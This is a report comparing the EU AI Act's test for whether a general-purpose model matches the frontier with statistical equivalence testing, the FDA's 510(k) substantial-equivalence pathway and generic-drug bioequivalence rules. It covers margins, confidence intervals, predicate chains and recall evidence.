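# Equivalence testing and substantial-equivalence rules as models for deciding whether an AI model matches the frontier

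## What the EU AI Act asks, and the statistics needed to answer it

Equivalence testing is a family of statistical methods for showing that two things are close enough to count as the same. Medicines regulators rely on it when a company asks to sell a copy of an existing drug. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a looser comparison called substantial equivalence, which allows a new device to be sold if the agency judges it comparable with one already on the market. Both ideas are decades old, and neither was designed for artificial intelligence.

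The equivalence rules for drugs and devices are relevant to AI because of the EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act puts its heaviest duties for AI models on the developers of general-purpose models that can do as much as the most advanced ones. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can handle a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Someone therefore has to decide whether a given model has caught up with the frontier. In this report, a parity test is any procedure for deciding this. No regulator is known to have adopted an equivalence test for this purpose, so the drug and device rules are at most something to borrow from.

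### The legal text

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The same wording appears in *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons. They guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own.) A model can therefore qualify by matching the most advanced models without exceeding them. The Act doesn't define "recorded", which presumably means measured and written down.

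Under *Article 51*, in the same European Commission edition, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers a model that has high-impact capabilities, as judged by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule). Point (b) covers a model that the Commission, the EU's executive, decides has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those in point (a). The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts who advise on the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

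The Act therefore uses "match" in the definition, for capabilities alone, and "equivalent" in point (b), for capabilities or impact. Under point (b), a model with modest test scores but an enormous number of users could in principle qualify. The Act does not explain how near to the frontier a model must be to meet either term.

Since capability is hard to measure, the legislators added a shortcut. Under Article 51(2) the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, and the figure is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The count is cumulative, so pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data all go into it. In recital 111 the legislators describe computation as only "one of the relevant approximations"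 for capability, and the threshold as an initial one. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds and to add benchmarks and indicators when the state of the art requires it. It would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that updates the details of a law. (Oddly, Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, and only paragraph 2 has a number in it.)

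For decisions under point (b) the Commission works from Annex XIII. The compliance company Holistic AI, in its copy of *Annex XIII*, gives seven criteria:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the computation that went into training, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
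- reach in the EU's internal market;
- the number of registered end-users.

Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of such criteria, but neither text gives them weights or sets a minimum benchmark score.

*Article 52* of the European Commission's edition sets out the procedure. The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A provider whose model meets the condition in point (a) must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the condition is met or the provider learns that it will be. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because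 of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, either because the provider should have notified it and did not, or on the basis of Annex XIII. A provider whose model is designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only for objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

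### How a provider contests the classification

Taken literally, Article 52(2) lets a provider avoid the extra duties if its model meets the requirement but poses no systemic risk. It does not plainly cover a provider that thinks its model is just not that capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) argues that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider can show that the risks are absent by showing that the capabilities are absent. A provider over the compute threshold could therefore use a parity test to avoid the extra duties, by establishing that its model does not match the frontier.

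The provider must supply the evidence. The Commission expects to see what the provider knows about the model's capabilities at the time of notification, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The duty to notify can arise before training starts, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run. A provider may therefore have to rely on forecasts from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can take in.

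The Commission then asks whether the provider has offered sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, the model's benchmark scores, and anything else that affects capability. A provider who concedes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and argues only that it poses no systemic risk, cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a model with mitigations still poses the risks they address.

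A provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider has the right to be heard and to see its file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

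In the paragraph of its guidelines that matters most for what a parity test would have to measure, the European Commission writes that it does not take high-impact capabilities to mean "a fixed level of capabilities", and that it expects the level to change as models improve. It also treats having such capabilities as the same thing as being "amongst" the most advanced models. This differs slightly from the question in Article 3(64), because a model can trail the leader by some distance and still belong to the leading group, depending on how widely one draws the group. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

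Little of this has changed since. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as systems used for hiring or credit assessment. The European Commission's consolidated text of that date shows no amendment to Article 51 or Article 52, and the National Law Review confirms that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

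The compute threshold could still change. An internal Commission note, which LexisNexis summarised in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass the existing threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July, and no delegated act on thresholds or benchmarks appears to have followed. CADE's summary of newer questions and answers from the Commission's AI Office, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, says that they cover compute thresholds and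 classification, and mentions no new capability test. The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Why "no significant difference" does not prove sameness

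Suppose a provider takes up the Commission's invitation and sends in benchmark results. The provider's model is the candidate, and the model it has to match is the reference. Even if the two are equally good, their scores will almost never be identical, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions that could be asked. The relevant gap, d, is the candidate's score minus the reference's over an endless supply of similar questions, so a negative d means the candidate is weaker.

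A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. In the most familiar test, the null hypothesis is that d equals zero. A test can mistakenly reject a true null hypothesis (a false alarm) or fail to reject a false one (a miss). Researchers fix the rate of false alarms in advance, by convention usually at 5%. The rate of misses depends on how big the real gap is and how much data they collect. Power is the chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses such a gap one time in five.

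A confidence interval gives the same information in a more useful form, as the range of values for d that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true d. The familiar test rejects its null hypothesis at the 5% level when the 95% interval excludes zero. Otherwise, people report "no significant difference".

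That last phrase misleads people constantly. Take a reference model that would answer 70% of a large bank of questions correctly, and a candidate that would answer 50%. Anyone who used both would notice. Now give each model its own random draw of 20 questions, and suppose that each scores exactly as expected, 14 right for the reference and 10 for the candidate. The observed difference is −20 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces, is

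√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 points. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about −50 to +10. Zero is inside. The test has found no significant difference between a model that gets seven questions in ten right and one that gets five.

Bad luck has nothing to do with it, since both models scored exactly what they should have. With 20 questions each, a test like this has a power of about 25% against a gap of 20 points, so it would miss the gap roughly three times in four. It takes about 90 questions each to raise the power to 80%. With 500 each, and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to between −26 and −14 and the gap is plain. (In practice both models usually answer the same questions, which tends to narrow the interval somewhat. The problem with small tests remains.)

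An interval from −50 to +10 is compatible both with two equal models and with a candidate that is far behind. To show that two models are alike, the tester has to reverse the null hypothesis, assuming that they differ by at least some amount that matters and checking whether the data can rule that out. The tester must set a number for that amount, called the equivalence margin and written δ (delta), before anyone sees the data.

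### Four tests and one margin

With d and δ in hand, four common tests differ only in where the confidence interval has to lie.

| Test | Null hypothesis | To reject it, the interval for d must |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | d is zero | leave out zero, on either side |
| Equivalence | d is −δ or lower, or +δ or higher | lie wholly between −δ and +δ |
| Non-inferiority | d is −δ or lower | lie wholly above −δ |
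| Superiority | d is zero or lower | lie wholly above zero |

(Drug regulators commonly use a 90% interval for equivalence, because the standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

Two models can be both significantly different and equivalent, because the tests for difference and equivalence have different null hypotheses. Suppose the margin is 5 points, an arbitrary choice, and a reference scores 70% and a candidate 68% on 10,000 questions each. The interval for d runs from about −3.3 to −0.7. It excludes zero, so the models differ significantly. It also lies entirely between −5 and +5, so they are equivalent. The gap is real but smaller than the amount that matters. An interval from +1 to +9 would show superiority, and therefore non-inferiority, but not equivalence, because the candidate might be better by more than the margin. The 20-question result passes none of the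 four tests.

In these terms, "match or exceed" looks one-sided, though the Commission does not use this vocabulary in its guidance on classification. A candidate far above the frontier qualifies, so no upper limit is needed, and a superiority test would demand too much because matching is enough. Showing that a model belongs in the class therefore takes something close to a non-inferiority test. A provider that wants its model excluded would need the opposite result, an interval that lies wholly below −δ. If the interval straddles −δ, the data support neither conclusion, and the outcome depends on which claim the law takes as its null hypothesis.

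### What the law leaves open

None of these tests can run on the Act as it stands, because the text lacks three things that they need.

The Act sets no margin. In the example with 10,000 questions, the candidate at 68% matches the reference if δ is 5 points but, on the same data, falls short if δ is half a point, because the whole interval lies below −0.5. Both margins are consistent with the word "match". The Act also doesn't specify a scale for the margin. Article 51 mentions benchmarks without naming any, and the choice matters because a model can equal the leaders at programming while trailing them badly at mathematics.

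The definition also does not specify which model to compare against. It refers to "the most advanced models" in the plural, and the Commission's guidelines add only that these are the most advanced at the time of notification. If the leading group ranges from 66% to 75% on some benchmark, a candidate at 68% scores above the weakest member but well below the best.

The guidelines put the burden of rebutting the presumption on the provider. To describe how strong the provider's evidence must be, the Act uses the phrase "sufficiently substantiated" and the guidelines use the word "manifestly", but neither specifies a confidence level, error rate or minimum number of questions. For the Commission's own finding that a model is "equivalent" under Annex XIII, neither text describes the required strength of evidence at all. The Commission might well consider 20 questions too few and 500 enough, but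 a provider can't learn beforehand from either text where between them the line falls.

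## The FDA's 510(k) pathway and comparison with an earlier device

For half a century, US device law has relied on a comparison with no general numerical threshold. Since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976, manufacturers have been able to sell most kinds of new medical device once FDA reviewers find them substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. Reviewers decide this case by case. The submission is called a 510(k), after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires it.

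As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Congress let existing devices stay on the market because it could not pull them all while the FDA reviewed them. If every new device had then faced a full review, the makers of the old devices would have had the market to themselves. The 510(k) pathway let competitors enter on the same terms and let improvements reach patients quickly.

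The comparison also settles which rules apply. US law sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls such as good manufacturing practice, class II devices also need special controls such as performance standards, and class III devices typically need premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must show on the device's own evidence that it is safe and effective. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* (2010), a new device falls into class III automatically unless it is substantially equivalent to a suitable predicate or the FDA reclassifies it. If it is equivalent, it takes the predicate's class and the predicate's duties, much as an AI model that matches the frontier takes on the frontier's duties under the EU AI Act. (Device makers want the match, though, and an AI provider may well want to avoid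 it.)

### The decision steps

Section 513(i) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines substantial equivalence. Congress added it in 1990 to write the FDA's existing practice into law. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the manufacturer must also submit information showing that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". A difference counts only if it is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features.

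The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's guidance for manufacturers and its own reviewers, turns this definition into a flowchart.

1. **Is the predicate legally marketed?** It can be a device from before May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has moved down from class III, or a device that came through the 510(k) pathway itself. The manufacturer proposes the predicate, and its age doesn't matter. The statute rules out devices that the FDA has removed from the market and devices that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. It does not rule out a device that its own manufacturer has recalled.

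2. **Do the two devices have the same intended use?** Intended use means the general purpose of the device, which reviewers work out from the proposed labelling. A new disease or patient group does not automatically make a new intended use. It does so when it raises questions that the predicate cannot help to answer. The FDA's example is a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue, whose maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Whether the device can destroy tissue safely is an old question. Whether destroying tissue in a maze-like pattern cures the patient is a new one, and it needs a clinical study.

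3. **Do they have the same technological characteristics?** If so, the device is substantially equivalent and the review is over. Identical devices are rare.

4. **Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?** A question is "different" if it did not apply to the predicate and it poses a significant concern for the new device. When one manufacturer replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser, reviewers have to ask what the heat does to the embryo, which nobody had to ask before. The laser fails. A knee implant with a new coating passes, because reviewers ask of any coating whether the body tolerates it and whether the implant stays fixed.

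5. **Are the test methods acceptable, and do the data show equivalence?** Reviewers look at performance data only after the device has passed the fourth step.

The FDA does not accept a "split predicate", in which a manufacturer takes the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another with a different intended use. It does allow several predicates if they share an intended use. It also allows "reference devices", which can support a test method in the fifth step but cannot replace the predicate in the earlier steps.

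If a device lacks a valid predicate, has a new intended use, or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, it goes into class III, and its manufacturer must seek premarket approval or use De Novo, a route for novel devices of lower risk. If the only problem is inadequate data, the manufacturer can submit again with better data. New intended uses account for only about 10% of refusals, and the FDA rarely refuses a device at the fourth step.

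If a regulator applied the FDA's steps for devices to AI models, nearly every pair of models would pass the second step by sharing an intended use, since developers offer general-purpose models for almost anything. The decision would depend mostly on the fourth step, where a reviewer would ask whether one model has an ability or a failing that nobody had to consider with the other.

### What takes the place of a margin

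The 2014 guidance sets no general equivalence margin (the δ of the previous section). The FDA leaves the acceptable level of data for each type of product to device-specific guidance, special controls and technical standards, some of which contain numbers. Under the general method, reviewers don't apply a single number. They first consider what kind of difference there is between the new device and the earlier one, and then require evidence on a sliding scale.

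The more a difference from the earlier device could affect safety or effectiveness, the more evidence the manufacturer has to provide. Reviewers first consider whether a description of the materials, design and specifications is enough. If it isn't, they consider bench tests, such as tests of strength or wear, then animal studies or tests of how living tissue reacts to the material. Clinical data from patients come last, and the FDA's main device review office said in 2014 that it requested them for fewer than 10% of submissions. By statute, reviewers may request only the information they need to decide on equivalence and must consider the least burdensome way of getting it.

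The review of a new glucose meter, which diabetics use to test their blood at home, comes close to being a statistical test. The manufacturer compares the new meter's readings with those of an accurate laboratory instrument, as was done for the predicate. Reviewers then decide whether the two meters are equally accurate. In the earlier notation, they are judging d, the difference between the candidate (the new meter) and the reference (the predicate). But the general guidance does not say how negative d may be before the new meter fails, or how sure the reviewers must be.

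"As safe and effective as" resembles a non-inferiority test with no stated margin. Two competent reviewers could apply different margins, and a manufacturer cannot be certain in advance which one it will face. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Evaluating Substantial Equivalence in 510(k) Submissions* (2014), the FDA began re-evaluating the programme in 2009 because critics thought it did too little to assure safety and industry found it unpredictable and opaque. That review produced the flowchart, which made the order of the questions clearer but did not specify a margin.

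### The case for judged comparison

Speed is the obvious advantage. In figures from 1987 that the Supreme Court cites, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) and 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval. More than 3,000 devices a year now enter the US market through 510(k)s, as Schmitt (2023) reports in *Expert*, an article for regulatory professionals. At 1,200 hours each, 3,000 reviews would occupy about 1,800 people full-time. At 20 hours each, they would occupy about 30. (Modern reviews surely take longer than those of 1987, so this gives only a sense of scale.)

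The pathway also lets the FDA focus its effort on riskier devices. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro defends it as the right approach for most devices and says it covers about 98% of those that need any premarket review. A new urinary catheter that differs from the old one in the shape of its tip probably does not need a clinical trial. If the FDA required one, patients would wait longer for a slightly better catheter, and reviewers would have less time for riskier devices such as heart valves.

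Recall statistics are weaker evidence against the 510(k) pathway than its critics sometimes suggest. The review article *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* summarises work by Zuckerman and colleagues, who found that 80 of 113 recalls (71%) in the FDA's most serious category from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). If these devices make up about 98% of those reviewed, they are underrepresented among serious recalls.

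*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a study of devices from 2008 to 2017, estimated the probability of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for devices with 510(k) clearance and 32.0% for devices with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. These results make it hard to argue that the ordinary 510(k) device is dangerous, but they don't prove that the lighter 510(k) review works better, because premarket approval handles the riskiest devices, which one would expect to go wrong more often.

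The best argument for expert judgement comes from cases where a score would have missed the problem. Hospitals check their sterilisers with biological indicators, which contain hardy bacterial spores. If the spores survive, a colour change or a glow shows staff that the load is not sterile. One manufacturer proposed an indicator with genetically engineered spores, whose glow came from an enzyme encoded by an added loop of DNA. According to the FDA, some spores could survive without enough of that DNA to glow, so a failed sterilisation would look like a success. The old and new indicators might well have agreed on an ordinary batch of tests, but a reviewer who knew how each one worked could see that the new one might fail in a way the old one could not. The FDA decided that the two were not equivalent.

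### Equivalent to something nobody tested

A comparison can show at most that the new device is as good as the old one, and Lora Lohr's pacemaker shows why that might not be enough. In October 1982 the manufacturer, Medtronic, notified the FDA that it meant to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. By the end of November the FDA had found the lead substantially equivalent to devices from before 1976. Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

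Lora Lohr sued Medtronic under Florida law. Medtronic argued that federal clearance shielded it from claims about the device's design, and the Supreme Court disagreed. Quoting the appeals court, it described the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". If the earlier device was dangerous, the later one could be equally dangerous and still be cleared. Nobody had formally reviewed the design of either device for safety under the 1976 law. The FDA had warned Medtronic in a letter that clearance was not official approval of the device.

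Lawyers who defend manufacturers have disputed that description ever since. Bexis (2017), on a blog about drug and device litigation, says it does not fit the modern process, even if it was accurate in the 1980s. vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the case concerned a temporary scheme for getting new devices to market while the FDA set up its programme. The law firm Butler Snow goes further and maintains that clearance does provide the reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness that Congress intended.

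Defenders of the 510(k) pathway are right about the dates. The FDA cleared Lohr's lead eight years before Congress added section 513(i), which explicitly requires a technologically different device to be as safe and effective as one on the market. The FDA also says that safety and effectiveness underlie every equivalence decision, and that it relies in part on its earlier finding about the predicate. But this defence depends on the quality of that earlier finding. A device cleared in 1982 can still be a predicate today, and the 1990 amendment did not require reviewers to reassess it.

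The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, examined the pathway at the FDA's request. It concluded in 2011 that equivalence to a predicate is not enough to demonstrate safety and efficacy, as Schmitt notes. Its committee thought the pathway's legal foundation was wrong for that purpose, though it did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe. It recommended that the FDA work on a new system combining review before sale with monitoring afterwards, but the FDA kept the 510(k).

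### Hips, mesh and long chains of predicates

Because a cleared device can serve as the next predicate, clearances form chains. Each link may be a fair comparison, yet no step in the flowchart asks anyone to compare the latest device with the first. Small differences can add up. (A statistical margin can drift in the same way.)

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for the ASR XL, a hip implant that its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. The chain runs through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of those devices were early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because of high failure rates. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, also cites metal-on-metal hips as a case in which people did not fully appreciate the differences between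 successive versions.

Heneghan and colleagues (2017) did similar work on transvaginal mesh, which surgeons implant to support sagging pelvic organs (prolapse). They found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately rested on two earlier devices, the Mersilene Mesh and the ProteGen Sling. The ProteGen Sling's maker had withdrawn it in 1999. They found no randomised trial evidence for any of the 61 devices at the time of clearance, and where trials did appear, they came a median of five years later. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for transvaginal repair of prolapse.

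Researchers chose these two notorious product families because they had gone wrong, so they show that a chain can carry a bad design forward but not how often it happens. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) gives a wider view and mostly documents missing information. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, and Mersilene had the most, with 183. Two predated the 1976 law, so the FDA's website had no safety or efficacy data for them, and six more had no public summaries. The summaries for the other three mentioned bench tests without giving results, and none contained clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders could not check the comparisons on which hundreds of later products depended.

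### Recalled predicates

Class I recalls, the most serious kind, are for devices likely to cause serious harm or death. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined all 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

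That percentage alone can't show that recalled predicates are risky, because the sample contains only devices that were later recalled. The researchers therefore also tracked the 265 further devices that used devices in the sample as predicates. Of the 156 sampled devices, 104 had served as predicates, and 50 of those had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

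Even the lower end of that interval is a large effect, but the absolute risk is probably still small. If the base rate is near the 0.9% over nine years that *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* gives for 510(k) devices, 6.4 times that is just under 6%. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different devices and periods, but it suggests that most devices with a recalled predicate don't have a serious recall themselves.

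A second study in the same issue of *JAMA* covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. Oddly, devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled. This may be because an older design has stayed in use long enough for its faults to show.

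Eric Henry, an industry adviser whom Schmitt interviewed, was not alarmed by either paper. He argued that manufacturers fix recalled products, and that a product still on the market in a cleared state counts as safe and effective. He added that a company cannot foresee its predicate's recall and that many recalls are minor corrections. That last point is fair for recalls in general but weak for Class I recalls, as Henry accepted. Fixing the old product also does not guarantee that the new one avoids the same fault. However, neither study can establish that the predicate caused the later recall, because some types of device are harder to build safely and matching may not have removed all of that difference.

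The statutory ban on certain predicates rarely applies to these devices, because manufacturers carry out most recalls themselves. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing the loophole would take an act of Congress.

### AI-enabled devices in the same chains

The FDA already compares AI products with predicates, but these products are narrow medical tools, mostly for reading scans, rather than general-purpose models. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 such products up to 2023, 668 of which were cleared through the 510(k) pathway.

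Some AI devices have predicates that contain no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) mapped the predicate networks of devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third originated from a non-AI device in the first generation. Of the 141 primary predicates for the AI devices cleared in 2024, 50 were not AI-based, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. All but four of the 141 had reached the market through a 510(k) themselves.

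To clear such a device, reviewers must have decided that software that learns from data raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness from a product that doesn't. That seems generous, because a program that has learned to spot tumours from one hospital's scans may do badly on another's, a problem that hardly arises with a simple measuring tool. Reviewers can reply that they ask whether any diagnostic product is accurate on the patients it will be used on, and that the performance data show whether it is. The wording of the fourth step is elastic enough to fit both readings.

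The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either side. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that recalls were uncommon but came soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. Only 368 of the 691 devices in the benefit-risk study had public summaries that described any study, and six of those described a randomised trial.

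510(k) clearance is also of limited use for ranking products against each other, because two devices can each be equivalent to their own predicates without being equivalent to one another. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that measure plaque in the coronary arteries, points out that clearance does not establish that measurements from the tools now on sale are comparable.

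### Attempts at repair

The FDA announced plans to modernise the pathway in 2018, and one idea was to steer manufacturers towards predicates no more than ten years old. The *JAMA* study's finding about older predicates suggests that an age limit could have excluded some of the safer ones.

A more substantial change came in 2019 with the Safety and Performance Based Pathway. For certain well-understood device types, such as urinary catheters and bone screws, the FDA publishes performance criteria, and a manufacturer can show that its device meets them instead of testing it side by side with the predicate. The manufacturer must still name a predicate to establish the intended use and to show that the technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, but a weak predicate no longer determines how well a new device must perform. The pathway is optional, and it is available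 only for device types the FDA understands well enough to write criteria for.

In September 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance on how to choose a predicate. It recommended devices that were cleared using well-established methods, met or exceeded expectations for safety and performance, and had no design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems linked to their use or design. A manufacturer that followed this advice would avoid many of the predicates that worried Kadakia and colleagues. But FDA guidance is only advice, even when final, and section 513(i) would still allow a recalled device as a predicate. The FDA lists the 2014 guidance, which includes the flowchart, as final.

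Replacing comparison with a full review of every device would not prevent all serious recalls either. In August 2026, Craven reported in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade had been subject to serious recalls. The researchers found no consistent set of characteristics that would have identified those devices in advance. They called for closer monitoring after sale, which the Institute of Medicine had also wanted fifteen years earlier.

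## Bioequivalence and the fixed numerical margin

Unlike a device maker, a generic drug company knows before testing what numerical margin its product must meet. The generic has the same active ingredient as the original, in the same amount and dosage form. The company must show that the two products are bioequivalent, meaning that they deliver the ingredient to the bloodstream at a very similar rate and to a very similar extent.

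Since the Hatch-Waxman Amendments of 1984, a US company making a generic drug has not had to repeat the trials that showed the active ingredient to be safe and effective. The FDA assumes that an ingredient that worked at certain blood levels will work at the same levels whoever makes the tablet. A lot of medicine relies on this assumption. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) puts generics at 69% of US prescriptions in 2008 and 16% of prescription spending.

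### Peak concentration, total exposure and the crossover

In a typical study, healthy volunteers swallow a tablet and give blood samples over the following hours or days. The concentration of the drug rises to a peak and then falls. Statisticians use the peak concentration (Cmax) as a proxy for how fast the body absorbs the drug, and the area under the concentration-time curve (AUC) as a measure of total exposure.

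Cmax is an imperfect measure of how fast the body absorbs a drug, because it also depends on the total amount absorbed and on when staff draw the blood. The FDA keeps it because the peak concentration can affect both benefit and side effects. A generic has to pass on both Cmax and total exposure, so an excellent match on total exposure can't make up for a poor match on Cmax.

The current international rules are in *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (M13A, 2024), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on technical requirements. M13A recommends a randomised crossover study, in which each volunteer takes both the generic and the original, in random order. Volunteers wait at least five half-lives between doses (a half-life is the time the body needs to clear half of the drug), by which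 point about 3% of the first dose is left. They fast for at least eight hours before each dose and four hours after it. The study must produce usable data from at least 12 people, and most studies submitted to the FDA enrol 24 to 36.

The crossover removes a large source of noise, the variation between people. Suppose one volunteer clears the drug quickly and has an AUC of 100 after the original and 95 after the generic, while a slower volunteer has 200 and 190. Their exposures differ by a factor of two, but each has a ratio of 0.95. If the two tablets had gone to separate groups, the variation between people would have hidden the 5% difference between the tablets.

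What remains is within-subject variation, the scatter in one person's readings when that person takes the same tablet on different days. Pharmacologists express it as a percentage of the person's average. (Giving two AI models the same benchmark questions has a similar effect, with questions in place of volunteers.)

### Rules that failed

Under an early FDA rule called 75/75, a generic passed if at least 75% of volunteers had an individual ratio of generic to original between 75% and 125%. The rule had some appeal because it was based on individual results as well as averages, but the outcome depended heavily on how variable the drug was. If within-subject variation is 25% and the two products are identical, only about 53% of volunteers will fall in the range, and a 24-person study will pass about 3% of the time. If variation is only 5%, a generic that delivers 18% less than the original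 will put about 90% of volunteers in the range and pass easily.

The FDA also used the ordinary test for a significant difference between the averages, so nearly identical products could fail if the study was very precise, and quite different products could pass if it was noisy. To deal with the noisy studies, the agency still required a non-significant difference but also required an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Statisticians call this combination the power approach. No other regulator ever adopted it, according to *Post hoc Power*, a page on BEBAC's specialist bioequivalence site.

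The added condition did not solve the problem. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, criticised his own agency's method in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). He took a small study with a margin of 20 units in either direction and an observed difference of 10 units, and varied only the standard error. The table adds the results of his own method, described below, for the same data.

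| Method | Standard error of 6 units | Standard error of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Power approach | Passes | Fails |
| Two one-sided tests | Fails | Passes |

The power approach can pass an imprecise study and fail a more precise one that finds the same difference. With a standard error of 6, a difference of 10 is not significant and the estimated power is just high enough, so the product passes. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant, so the product fails. A company with a slightly mismatched product would therefore do best with a study barely precise enough to qualify.

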